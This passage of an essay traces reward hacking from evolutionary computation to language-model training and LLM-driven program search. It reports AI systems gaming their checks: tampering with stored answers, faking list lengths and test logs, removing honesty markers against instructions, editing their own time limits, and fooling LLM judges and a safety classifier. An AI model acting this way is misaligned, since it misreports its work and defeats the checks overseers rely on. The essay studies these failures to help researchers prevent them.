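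The formula also estimates the benefit of retraining. If developers cover the same distance in $k$ equal rounds and train a new reward model on fresh feedback for each, the gain increases by $\beta d \ln k$. In the example, four rounds would raise the gain from zero to about 5.1. This assumes that each new reward model is as accurate for the current language model as the first was for the original, and that the distances covered in each round add up to the total. In 2022, Anthropic was already updating its reward models and language models about once a week with new human feedback.

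### Language models as judges

Developers and researchers now often use a language model as the judge, because it can mark an answer or apply a label without special training. But what a text says about itself can influence the model's judgement. ACES, a system by Julien Pourcel and colleagues, evolves varied programming puzzles and uses a language model to label the skills each puzzle requires. Dharna and colleagues cite it as a case where language models manipulated a labelling system. The generating model could add comments to a puzzle's code that suggested the desired skills, and the judge would label the puzzle with those skills whether or not it required them.

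*Rainbow Teaming*, by Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues (2024), describes an evolutionary search for prompts that make a chatbot give unsafe answers. In the standard version, a language model compared two answers and chose the more harmful one. In another version, the fitness was the probability of "unsafe" reported by Llama Guard, a safety classifier. This version's prompts scored better than the standard version's according to Llama Guard but worse according to GPT-4, which had no part in the selection, while the standard version gave more balanced results. The Llama Guard version had partly selected for prompts that triggered the classifier instead of prompts that produced unsafe answers, and this was visible only because a second judge scored the same prompts.

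In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Yulai Zhao and colleagues found a cruder exploit. They trained a language model to solve problems, using a second model, the judge, to check each answer against the correct one. Training collapsed, and the first model began to write only an opening such as "Thought process:", because the judge often marked this as correct. The researchers then trained a new judge with about 20,000 additional examples of answers cut off after their opening and labelled wrong, and it almost never accepted such openings. Machado and colleagues made the same repair after each run, and their experience suggests that one round won't be enough if the search continues.

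Some developers have responded by avoiding learned judges where they can. When DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model, published in January 2025, it based the rewards for mathematics and code on checks that a program could run. The company said that a neural reward model might suffer from reward hacking in large-scale training, and that retraining one would take more resources and complicate the process. Such retraining would have been something like evolution control, and DeepSeek chose a score that didn't need it. Programs that check answers have their own flaws, as GenProg's history shows, and they can't check whether advice is kind or an essay is well written.

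For such qualities, developers still depend on human feedback or models of it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Before the release, some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the automatic evaluations and user trials looked good. OpenAI gave those results more weight than the testers' judgement, which was slower to obtain but better. In 2026, Dharna and colleagues concluded that large pretrained models had not resolved such failures and could make them worse.

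### Which parts of evolution control returned

Most of evolution control has a counterpart in the training of language models:

| Evolution control | Counterpart |
|---|---|
| Score selected candidates with the true function | People compare samples of the current model's answers |
| Score whole generations with the true function | Rounds of new human feedback between training runs |
| Retrain the surrogate on the new scores | Retrain the reward model on the new comparisons |
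| Check more often when the surrogate's error grows | No standard equivalent |

Instead of using the last rule, developers commonly penalise a language model for moving far from its starting point, because the reward model is more likely to be accurate near that point. The penalty limits how much the language model can exploit the reward model's errors, but the developer usually chooses its size. Jin's rule measured the error during the run and added true evaluations when they were needed. With human judges, this would make labelling costs unpredictable, which may be one reason the rule hasn't become routine.

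Christiano and colleagues cited Picbreeder and other work on interactive evolution in a sentence about human preferences outside reinforcement learning, but they did not cite Jin, Olhofer and Sendhoff. They said that their basic approach followed that of Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag. In that 2011 method, a robot demonstrated a behaviour, an expert ranked it against earlier ones, and a model learned from the rankings before the robot tried again. Schoenauer was the evolutionary researcher whose underground rock layouts had scored well before an expert found fault with them. So at least one line of descent runs directly from evolutionary computation to reward models, although the term "evolution control" did not carry over.

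In 2019, Lehman compared surrogates to reward models and called surrogate-assisted evolution the closest match in his field to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a system when accurate feedback takes too many resources to give every time. He was particularly interested in using surrogates to choose which candidates get a true evaluation. Christiano's team had tried a version of this in 2017, training several reward models and asking people about the clips on which the models disagreed most. This improved performance on some tasks and reduced it on others.

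## Selection without a single overall score

Checking a surrogate or retraining a reward model can make a score more accurate, but the search still ranks every candidate by that score. Some evolutionary researchers gave up the overall ranking instead.

Kenneth Stanley was breeding pictures on Picbreeder, which he helped build, starting from one that looked like an alien's face. He noticed that the eyes had moved down and now looked like the wheels of a car, and he soon had a recognisable car without having set out to make one. According to Lehman and colleagues, this gave him the idea for novelty search, which selects candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones and ignores how close they are to the goal.

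### Novelty search in a maze

Lehman and Stanley tried novelty search on the simulated maze robot whose fitness function led it into dead ends. It works like this:

1. The experimenter chooses how to describe a candidate's behaviour. For the maze robot, the description was the point where it finished.
2. The program runs each candidate and compares its behaviour with the rest of the population and with an archive of earlier candidates.
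3. It calculates the candidate's novelty, which is the average distance to the $k$ most similar behaviours.
4. The most novel candidates reproduce. Any candidate whose novelty exceeds a threshold also joins the archive, which discourages the search from going back over old ground.
5. The program separately checks whether a candidate has reached the goal, and stops if one has.

If $\mu_i$ is the $i$-th nearest neighbour of candidate $x$, its novelty is

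$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

With $k = 2$, a robot that finishes 1 and 3 units from its two nearest neighbours has a novelty of 2, and one that finishes 20 and 30 units away has a novelty of 25. The first robot to enter a dead end therefore scores well, but once several have finished there, selection favours robots that finish elsewhere, even if further from the goal.

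The table shows how many runs solved each maze. The control runs selected parents at random.

| Maze | Fitness | Random selection | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | – | 5 of 100 |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed about a third as many evaluations as fitness-based search. In tests with a simulated two-legged robot, novelty search produced robots that walked 4.0 metres on average in 15 seconds, compared with 2.9 metres for robots selected for distance. More than 40% of the distance-based runs ended with robots that took fewer than four steps. A robot can gain some distance by falling forward, but novelty search soon stops rewarding falls because they are no longer new.

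The last row of the table shows where novelty search fails. With two walls removed, a robot could leave the maze and finish at many new places without learning to get round a corner.

Novelty search also depends on how behaviour is described. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its fitness, so that all robots at the same distance from the goal looked alike, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. But a long description, with 200 positions along each robot's route (400 numbers), did not significantly reduce performance.

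### The case against ambitious objectives

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, concluded more broadly that "most ambitious objectives do not illuminate a path to themselves." A fitness function usually rewards resemblance to the goal, so it works only if the steps towards the goal also resemble it. For an ambitious goal, they often don't. The ancestors of humans included flatworms, but a breeder who selected flatworms for their likeness to humans would not have produced humans. Nobody can reward the right intermediate steps either, because nobody knows what they are until someone has reached the goal. A larger or more varied population doesn't supply this information. On this view, a search that collects many different candidates has a better chance of including the steps that turn out to matter.

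Their evidence includes Picbreeder, where the immediate ancestors of most recognisable pictures did not resemble them. Brian Woolley and Stanley set some of these pictures as goals for the same algorithm that had produced them, and it couldn't effectively evolve them again. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, Stanley and Lehman later extended the argument to research funding and education.

The Picbreeder result may have another explanation. Users would have been pleased with a car, a butterfly, a skull or many other things, whereas Woolley and Stanley's search had to find one particular picture. That difference would make the users' task easier even if pursuing a fixed target does not hinder a search.

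The maze experiments are better evidence because novelty search and fitness-based search had the same target. Lehman and Stanley evolved small programs to steer robots through 360 randomly generated mazes, with ten runs per maze for each method. Novelty search solved significantly more mazes than fitness-based search or random selection. But all three methods got worse as the shortest route to the goal got longer, and none reliably solved many mazes with routes of more than 80 steps. The experiment supports the claim that distance to the goal becomes a poor guide on hard problems, but it doesn't show that novelty search can reach a chosen ambitious goal.

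The fitness function was also a weak baseline. It measured distance in a straight line, through the walls, so every dead end near the goal earned a high score. Measuring distance along the corridors would have led the robots out of the dead ends. Lehman and Stanley could reply that this requires a map of the maze, and that nobody has an equivalent for really ambitious problems. That is fair, although they also used some knowledge of the problem when they chose to describe a robot by where it finished.

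### What novelty search does to an exploit

The maze's fitness function was deceptive but not exploitable, because a robot could get the highest score only by reaching the goal. The experiments therefore show that novelty search can escape dead ends, but not that it can cope with a faulty evaluator.

If the program checking for success had contained a bug like the one in Robert Feldt's aircraft simulator, it might have counted a robot as successful when its position became not-a-number. Novelty search would then have stopped as soon as it found such a robot, just as fitness-based search would. It might have found one sooner, since broken simulations tend to produce unusual behaviour. In 2010, Heather Goldsby and Betty Cheng used novelty search to find hidden bugs in models of software.

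Novelty search prevents an exploit from taking over the population, because each copy makes the others less novel. But when the run ends, the experimenter still has to choose a candidate to use, and if they choose by the faulty score, they will pick the exploit.

### A robot that walked on its elbows

*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes MAP-Elites, a method that keeps the fitness function but only compares candidates that have similar features. The experimenter chooses a few features, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides their possible values into a grid of cells. The program fills some cells with random candidates. It then repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random, mutates the candidate in it, and measures the offspring's features and fitness. The offspring takes the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or holds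 a less fit candidate. At the end, the experimenter has the fittest candidate found for each combination of features.

Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, used the method to prepare a six-legged robot for injury. They described each gait by the share of time that each foot spent on the ground, rounded to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. With six legs, this gives

$$5^6 = 15{,}625$$

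cells, and evolution in a simulator filled about 13,000 of them with the fastest gait it could find. When the researchers damaged the real robot, it tried promising gaits from the map and updated its predictions after each trial. It typically found one that worked after about eight trials, in roughly a minute. A standard hand-designed gait had slowed to around 0.04 metres per second on the damaged robot, while the replacements typically reached 0.17 to 0.24.

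One cell was for gaits in which no foot touched the ground. The team assumed it would stay empty, but MAP-Elites filled it with a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Lehman and colleagues present this as a legitimate solution. The gait also showed that the description of behaviour measured only foot contact, not contact by the rest of the leg.

Ecarlat and colleagues used MAP-Elites to find ways for a robot arm to move a small box to as many places as possible. In a follow-up experiment, they disabled the gripper so that it couldn't open or close, and expected the arm to push the box clumsily. Instead, some of the evolved movements struck the box in a way that forced the gripper open, and the gripper then held the box firmly.

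Ordinary fitness-based search can also work around a disabled part. In 1996 David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen were evolving controllers for a simulated arm whose main motor had stopped working because of a bug. The evolved controllers turned the arm by swinging its elbow slowly one way and whipping it back. The researchers noticed only because evolution was taking five times as long as usual. With MAP-Elites, an experimenter can look for occupied cells that ought to be impossible. An ordinary search for the fastest gait would probably have discarded the elbow walker before anyone saw it.

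A map can also confine an exploit to some of its cells. In one of Karl Sims's trials, a 10-metre tower would score about 0.5 metres per second by falling over and beat a 1-metre creature that crawls at 0.3. If the map has a cell for each height, the crawler competes only with other 1-metre creatures, which score 0.05 by falling, so it keeps its cell. This works because the exploit depends on height. If the cells grouped creatures by number of blocks instead, tall towers could win in every cell.

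### One test at a time

Genetic programming usually adds up a program's errors on all its tests. One earlier way to improve the sum was to give harder tests more weight. Klein and Spector (2008), in *Genetic Programming with Historically Assessed Hardness*, multiplied each error by $1.01 - s$, where $s$ is the share of programs that had solved the test. An error on a test that 10% of programs had solved counts about eight times as much as one on a test that 90% had solved.

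Lexicase selection, which Lee Spector introduced in 2012 according to the *Lexicase Selection Bibliography*, chooses parents without adding up their test scores. To choose one parent, the algorithm puts the tests in random order and keeps only the candidates that do best on the first test. From those, it keeps the best on the second test, and so on until one candidate is left. If several remain after the last test, it picks one at random. For the next parent, it shuffles the tests again.

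Suppose three programs make these errors on three tests:

| Program | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 7 | 1 | 8 |

B has the lowest sum, so selection on the total picks B, but lexicase selection never does. If test 2 comes first, only A survives, and if test 3 comes first, only C does. If test 1 comes first, A and C are tied and the next test decides between them. A and C are each chosen half the time.

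In *Solving Uncompromising Problems with Lexicase Selection*, Helmuth, Spector and Matheson (2014) recommend lexicase selection for problems where a good result on one test can't make up for a bad one on another, as in most programming. A solves two of the three tests perfectly, and its offspring may keep that ability and improve on the third, while B gets nothing right.

Lexicase selection would also have changed GenProg's search. With five old tests and one bug test, GenProg's weighted sum scored a variant that passed only the bug test above the unrepaired program, which passed only the old tests. Lexicase selection would choose between the two by whichever test came first, so it would pick the unrepaired program five times out of six.

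But changing the order of the tests doesn't help if they all share a flaw. GenProg's empty list passed every test of the sorting program, so lexicase selection would choose it as often as a correct program. If only one test is faulty, lexicase selection may favor an exploit more than adding up the scores would. When a single candidate does best on one faulty test out of ten, it becomes a parent at least 10% of the time, however badly it does on the other nine.

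The general advantage of lexicase selection is also in dispute. In *Was Tournament Selection All We Ever Needed?*, Geiger, Briesch and colleagues (2025) compared a version of it with tournament selection on the task of finding formulas that fit data. Tournament selection draws a few candidates at random and picks the one with the lowest total error. With each generation scored on a random tenth of the training cases, the two methods performed about equally well, and tournament selection was much faster.

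Changing the cases also narrowed the gap between errors on the training data and errors on held-out tests in most settings, especially for tournament selection. This suggests that, for this kind of problem, changing the cases can produce much of the benefit that researchers had attributed to keeping the results separate. On the smallest version of one artificial problem, however, both methods did better when they used all the cases every time.

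### An agent that watched the water

Lehman and Stanley answered the objection that novelty is just another objective by arguing that an ordinary objective marks a place for the search to go, whereas novelty depends on where the search has already been. This distinction matters more for deception than for exploitation. A program still has to calculate novelty, and a candidate may find an easy way to score well on it, as the robots did when they wandered outside the open maze.

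Reinforcement learning researchers also reward agents for seeing new things, a practice with its own history in that field. In 2023 the programmer Peter Whidden described an agent he had trained to play *Pokémon Red*. To make it explore, he rewarded it whenever the picture on the screen differed enough from those it had seen before. The agent instead stayed in a spot with animated water and flowers, where the movement kept producing pictures that counted as new. Whidden raised the number of pixels that had to differ, and the agent began to explore further.

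Yuri Burda and colleagues had built a similar trap deliberately in 2018. They rewarded agents for seeing things they couldn't predict, then put a television in a maze and let the agents switch it to random channels. The television greatly slowed the agents' progress through the maze. Whidden could remove the exploit by raising the threshold because the water changed only a small part of the screen. A random television picture would pass almost any threshold, so the reward has to be based on what the agent can learn rather than on noise.

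### Later uses

Archives of varied behaviour proved useful for exploration in deep reinforcement learning. Lehman, Clune and Stanley (2018) presented a method for games with rare or misleading rewards in *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*. Go-Explore stores the places it has reached, returns to one of them, and explores from there. In 2019 the Go-Explore team reported an average of more than 43,000 points on *Montezuma's Revenge* without using game-specific knowledge, compared with 11,347 for the best previous method. Go-Explore is another remedy for deception, and the team still measured success by the game's score.

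Lehman suggested in 2019 that quality diversity, the family of methods that includes MAP-Elites, could help find rare failures in AI systems. Testers want many different failures, but an ordinary search tends to return variations on one. Rainbow Teaming later applied MAP-Elites to chatbots, with a cell for each combination of risk type and attack style. The search could still exploit the score within each cell, and one version of Rainbow Teaming did so by fooling its safety classifier.

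Reinforcement learning research has also used lexicase selection. *MGPO* (2026), which describes a training method for protein design, includes a variant that treats each component of the reward as a separate test and adds novelty as another. The variant shuffles these tests each time it chooses a survivor. Exact ties are rare because the scores are continuous, so it keeps every candidate that scores within a certain tolerance of the best.

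When selection considers each reward separately, a large score on one can't outweigh failures on all the others, as it can when the scores are added together. That could make some kinds of reward hacking less common, but the maze, robot and formula-fitting experiments measured success, variety or generalisation, not how often exploits occurred. A direct test would train models on the same flawed reward with and without separate selection and compare how often they exploited it. Separate selection might not reduce exploitation, because with four reward components and a novelty measure, each comes first in a fifth of the choices. A candidate that clearly beats the rest by exploiting one faulty component would therefore still be selected at least that often.

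## Evolutionary search with language models

Novelty search, MAP-Elites and lexicase selection change how a search chooses parents. Since 2023, researchers have also changed how it makes offspring, by using language models to write them. Classical genetic programming mutates code at random, and GenProg could only copy, swap and delete statements that a program already contained. A language model trained on a vast amount of code can write new statements that will probably run and may be useful.

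### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's FunSearch pairs a language model with an automatic evaluator. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) applied it to the cap set problem, which asks how many points one can choose from a grid without any three lying on a line. The grid has three positions along each dimension, and lines wrap around at the edges. In two dimensions, the grid has nine points, and the largest such set has four. In eight dimensions, it has 6,561 points, too many for a brute-force search.

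FunSearch evolves only a short function that gives each point a priority. Fixed code goes through the points from the highest priority to the lowest and adds each one unless it would complete a line. In two dimensions, a function that gives every point the same priority is good enough. Going through the points in order, the fixed code accepts (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) and rejects the other five. In higher dimensions the order matters much more, so FunSearch improves the function in a loop:

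1. It picks one of several separately evolving populations, called islands, and draws two programs from it, favouring high scores and short code.
2. It puts both programs in a prompt, the lower-scoring one first, labels them as versions 0 and 1, and adds the opening line of version 2.
3. The language model writes the rest of version 2.
4. The evaluator runs the new program within limits on time and memory. It discards programs that fail or give invalid output, and stores the others with their scores.
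5. From time to time, FunSearch wipes the worse half of the islands and restarts each with a copy of a top program from a surviving island.

FunSearch drew about a million samples from a fast model whose weights never changed, and found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the previous record was 496. The evolved programs were short enough to read. The researchers noticed that a program for a related problem treated certain groups of coordinates alike. They restricted the search to sets with that symmetry and soon found much larger ones.

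The fixed code also limits cheating. A priority function can only reorder the points, so it can't produce an invalid set unless it interferes with the code around it. Danny Hillis's sorting networks were limited in a similar way, because they could only rearrange the numbers they were given.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, can evolve much larger pieces of code. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes it as an evolutionary system in which a language model mutates the better programs and an evaluator, usually written by the user, serves as the fitness function. One early result was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best was 49, from a method Volker Strassen published in 1969.

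Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*) gave 11 mathematicians access to AlphaEvolve for three months. The mathematicians ran more than 2,300 experiments, and several published papers on their findings. A run could last for days and produce tens of thousands of programs, often thousands of lines long, so nobody could read them all.

The mathematicians spent much of their effort designing the score. One of them wanted a small number of hyperplanes that together slice every edge of a shape, but the search got no credit for coming close. The AlphaEvolve team suggested giving partial credit, with a heavy penalty for each missed edge. The mathematician had already warned that slicing 99% of the edges is a very different problem from slicing all of them. Evolutionary computation researchers had faced the same choice between a score that doesn't register partial progress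 and one that rewards the wrong thing.

### Candidates that interfered with the evaluator

Alexander Novikov, who worked on both systems, told Dharna and colleagues that language models are particularly prone to reward hacking when their code is run to judge its correctness. Some FunSearch programs changed their input arguments or global variables. Others returned identical vectors, or complex numbers where the scoring code was meant for real ones. Complex numbers can defeat an evaluator that adds up squared errors and rewards a low total, for instance, because an error of *i* contributes −1.

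In one case, the evaluator compared each program's output with a correct answer stored in memory. A program found the answer's address and changed the answer to one that was easier to match. Novikov doesn't say which problem this was or how the team stopped it. A GenProg variant had once deleted its answer file, but that gave all the other variants perfect scores too. If the evaluator restores the answer before each candidate runs, only the programs that tamper with it benefit, so selection can spread the trick.

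One of the mathematicians using AlphaEvolve reported that it had created a new type of list and changed what "length" meant for it. A Python program can define its own kind of list, including the code that runs when another part of the program requests the list's length. If the score is the number of points in a list, a list that holds ten points but returns a length of 1,000 gets a score of 1,000. AlphaEvolve can't modify the evaluation function, but it can still inflate the score in such a case because the evaluation function runs code that the candidate program supplied.

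Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, published an exploit of this kind as a success. In February 2025 it announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write faster kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on Nvidia's chips. Sakana reported kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as the usual versions. Within a day or so, a user reran one that Sakana had listed as 150 times faster and found it was about three times slower.

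The same user noticed that the kernel passed the correctness check only if the standard version ran first. The kernel's output had probably landed in memory that still held the standard version's answer, so a kernel that did little or no work appeared correct. Sakana acknowledged that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases, and that it had also found other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. The company said it had strengthened the evaluation and would revise its paper.

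Sakana's earlier AI Scientist ran machine learning experiments and wrote papers about them. When its experiments exceeded a two-hour time limit, it edited the code to allow four hours. In another run, it made a script restart itself endlessly. Dharna and colleagues quote its developers as saying such attempts were easy to spot and patch at the time.

In May 2025, Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues at Sakana and the University of British Columbia introduced the Darwin Gödel Machine, which evolves coding agents that rewrite their own code. The system keeps an archive of agents, picks one, has it modify itself, and tests the result on programming problems. The share of SWE-bench problems the agents solved rose from 20% to 50%.

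Some agents wrote fake logs saying that they had run the tests and passed. The developers therefore added a separate score for not inventing such results. It relied on markers that the agent's code added to the log whenever the agent really used a tool. Some agents removed the code for these markers, although their instructions forbade it, and the score then falsely indicated that the problem was gone. The developers caught this because the archive records every change. The scoring function was intact, but the candidates controlled the evidence it used, as Douglas Lenat's heuristic did when it added its name to other discoveries.

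### Five missing characters

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually complete account of an exploit, with scores before and after the repair. While a language model reads a long text, it stores data about every token (a word or part of a word) in a cache. The researchers used OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, to search for a rule for discarding most of this data without making the model's answers much worse.

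Each candidate ranked the tokens and returned the positions of those to keep. In a typical test, it had to discard 88% of the tokens. The score measured how well the language model then answered questions about the text.

Two of four runs produced rules that scored 95.6, almost the same as the 95.7 for keeping every token, because the rules did keep every token. The original code sorted the tokens so that the best *k* came last, then selected those with `[-k:]`. In both runs, the model had deleted that expression, and the evaluator did not count the tokens returned. After the researchers restored the expression, the two rules scored 68.2 and 27.0, compared with 84.6 for the best rule from their main experiments.

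The exploit reappeared in a longer run. After 1,073 rounds, the best program was legitimate and scored 90.7 on a slightly easier test. By round 1,264, a program with the same missing expression had scored 95.6 and replaced it. This time the deletion was in code that the researchers had marked as off limits.

They traced both exploits to a missing check on output length. The repaired evaluator rejects a list of the wrong length as invalid instead of giving it a low score. Finding this exploit took no knowledge of how the evaluator worked, so random deletion, which GenProg used, could also have found it. A check that the output keeps everything would have belonged with Westley Weimer's checks for empty programs.

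### Restricting what the model may edit

AlphaEvolve and OpenEvolve let users mark the part of a program that the search may change. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that exploits were more frequent and more subtle when the model could rewrite a whole file than when it made limited edits. In one task, programs had to place AI models on graphics chips without exceeding the chips' memory. A rewritten program deleted the variable that held the memory limit, caught the resulting error and continued without a limit. In another task, a program cut the cost of sending data between cloud providers by 90%, partly by not sending some of the data.

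They recommend starting with limited edits so that code outside the marked region can't change, which works only if the software enforces the markers. In the version of OpenEvolve that Poudel and colleagues used, the standard prompt didn't mention the markers, and the code that applied the model's edits accepted changes anywhere in the file. They estimate that rejecting edits outside the markers would take about ten lines of code.

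Even enforced markers wouldn't stop every exploit. They would have protected the selection code in the longer cache run, but not in the first two, where the model was allowed to edit it. They also wouldn't help when a program inside the marked region returns a list with a false length. An evaluator could avoid that problem by having the candidate write its answer to a file as plain numbers, then reading and scoring that file in a separate process. This would also keep the candidate from accessing the stored answer in memory.

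Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, recommends checking that code outside the marked region is unchanged. It also suggests several other precautions:

- Reject programs that use certain Python features, such as those that run text as code or give access to the operating system.
- Run each program twice on the same input and compare the results.
- Be suspicious of a program that finishes in microseconds, because it has probably memorised the answer.
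- Keep the scoring code in a file that the language model can't see.
- Use fixed random seeds, then test the winners on data that the search never used.

The last two steps depend on each other. A fixed seed gives every candidate the same test, so none wins by luck, but it also lets programs fit the details of that test. Nick Jakobi changed his simulations from trial to trial to prevent this. With a fixed seed, the fresh data at the end has to expose the overfitting. Fresh data won't expose a false length, because that trick works on any data. The guide's bans don't prevent it either, since defining a new kind of list uses none of the banned features.

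Google Cloud doesn't report how well these measures work. DeepMind's interface for AlphaEvolve adds a critique agent, a language model that checks the user's setup for known weaknesses before an expensive run begins. The mathematicians found it useful, but exploits remained common, and Bäuerle and colleagues say there is limited evidence that many of their tools work. The agent works from a list of patterns the AlphaEvolve team has already seen, so it is probably weakest against new exploits.

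### What an audit of the winners found

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, measured how much difference checking the winning programs makes. They studied 600 runs on five tasks with three search methods. As a control, they had the same language model write each program from the task description, without showing it any earlier attempts.

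On one task, programs had to schedule 300 database transactions to finish as quickly as possible. One method's best program scored 5.06 times as high as the best independent one, but it had scheduled only three transactions. When the researchers counted only programs that scheduled all 300 and gave both sides the same amount of computation, the ratio fell to 1.02.

| Task | What the scorer accepted | Runs whose best program did this |
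|---|---|---|
| Scheduling transactions | 3 of 300 transactions scheduled | 3 of 120 |
| Sending data between clouds | No data sent | 2 of 113 |
| Sending data between clouds | A false price | 2 of 113 |
| Serving language models | 2% of requests answered | 22 of 120 |
| Packing circles | Nothing improper | 0 of 120 |
| Placing points (Heilbronn problem) | Nothing improper | 0 of 120 |

The evaluators for the last two tasks check that the output is valid before scoring it. These results suggest that a complete check can prevent such exploits, though one is easier to write for a geometry problem than for a database.

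Even a rare exploit can become the reported result, because researchers usually keep the best of many runs. On the scheduling task, 2.5% of runs ended in an exploit. At that rate, the chance of at least one exploit in 40 independent runs is about 64%. Selection also spreads an exploit within a run. In the worst scheduling run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit.

Rerunning a winning program doesn't always reveal the problem. In the cloud task, the simulator calculated the cost from prices that the program itself supplied. A program that stated false prices got the same low cost on every run, and Oved and colleagues caught it only by comparing its prices with the real network's.

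After the audit, and with equal computation, evolution beat independent sampling by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and method. This shows that an unchecked exploit can make a search method look far better than it is. Evolution's advantage was larger with a different language model, so the small margins can't be assumed to hold in general.

### A second agent that screens parents

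Audits usually come after a run, when an exploit may already have taken over the population. Vesper, a system from NEC, has a second agent read each candidate's code before the candidate can become a parent. If the agent decides that a program exploits the scoring, Vesper excludes it. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, tested this on a standard problem, placing 26 circles in a unit square to maximize the sum of their radii.

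The total area of the circles can't exceed that of the square, which gives a simple upper limit on the score:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{26} r_i \;\le\; \sqrt{26\sum_{i=1}^{26} r_i^2} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{26}{\pi}} \approx 2.88$$

Without the second agent, the stronger of two coding models produced scores above 10 billion. After these runs, the researchers discarded every score above 3 and compared the best remaining scores with those from runs that used the agent. Some runs also gave the coding model access to a database of earlier attempts.

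| Coding model | Database | Best score with screening | Best score without | Candidates flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | yes | 2.63110 | 2.63599 | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | no | 2.63599 | 2.63599 | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | yes | 2.61232 | 2.63598 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | no | 2.62721 | 2.63586 | 0% |

Screening stopped the impossible scores, since none appeared in the runs that used it. But it never improved the best valid score, and in three of the four comparisons that score was lower with screening. The table shows a tie at best for the stronger model, although Ishibashi and colleagues write that screening helped it. Screening also used part of a fixed budget, so those runs tried fewer programs. With only two runs per setting, the small differences may be due to chance.

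The exploits may have done little harm here because the stronger model could reach a record-level score with only a tenth of its budget. On a harder problem, an exploit could take over before the search found a good solution. Circle packing also has a known upper limit, so a one-line check can catch impossible scores. An agent that reads the code would be more useful where nobody knows what score is possible.

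The results do support the researchers' other finding, that the stronger model exploited the scoring more often. If the weaker model had independently had a 7.8% chance of cheating on each of its roughly 100 attempts, the chance of seeing no cases would have been about 1 in 4,000. This finding seems to conflict with Poudel and colleagues' advice to use a stronger model because it is more likely to respect markers that the software doesn't enforce. They didn't test that advice, and both could be right, since a model may respect an explicit limit and still exploit a weakness nobody has mentioned.

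Ishibashi and colleagues also state, too broadly, that no existing framework had a mechanism to detect such exploits. FunSearch discarded programs with invalid output before they could become parents, and Cheng and colleagues describe a later system, ShinkaEvolve, that allowed only correct programs to reproduce. Later in 2025, Robert Lange and colleagues at Sakana added language models to check candidate kernels for errors and filter them during the search.

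People had also screened candidates themselves. Karl Sims and Robert Feldt inspected winners after a run, and in interactive evolution a person judged every candidate before it could reproduce. The new part of Vesper's screening is that an agent reads every candidate's code during the run and looks specifically for exploits, including tricks that nobody has written a rule against. The agent is a language model, and such judges can be exploited too. As with Charles Ofria's filter for fast replicators, the exploits that spread will be the ones the agent misses.

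### Fine-tuning with evolution strategies

In all these systems, evolution changes programs and leaves the language model unchanged. Qiu and colleagues instead used evolution strategies to train the model, and they list "less tendency to reward hacking" among the method's advantages over reinforcement learning. Their direct evidence is the experiment on short answers, in which the model sometimes produced meaningless symbols when trained with GRPO but not when trained with evolution strategies.

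Each training step uses only 30 noisy copies of the model. Earlier work had used populations of 10,000 or more on far smaller models, so it was surprising that 30 copies were enough for a model with billions of parameters. The method also needs less memory than reinforcement learning because it doesn't calculate a gradient through the model.

Whether averaging over these copies prevents an exploit, as the researchers suggest, depends on how wide the exploit is compared with the noise. Suppose there is only one parameter, and honest behaviour scores 0.8 throughout a wide region. Elsewhere, an exploit scores 1 within half a standard deviation of the noise on either side of one point, and everything around it scores 0. About 38% of the copies centred on that point will use the exploit, for an average score of 0.38, so honest behaviour scores higher. If the exploit works within two standard deviations,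 about 95% of the copies will use it, and their average score will be higher than that of honest behaviour. A reward for brevity that ignores meaning may have an exploit that wide, since many kinds of nonsense are short.

A small population also gives a rare discovery a large influence on the next step. The method rescales the 30 scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If 29 copies score the same and one finds an exploit, that copy's rescaled score is about 5.4 and each of the others gets about −0.19. The next step therefore moves towards the exploit, however small its advantage was. The search may still not reach it, because the next 30 copies have to find the exploit again from a slightly different starting point.

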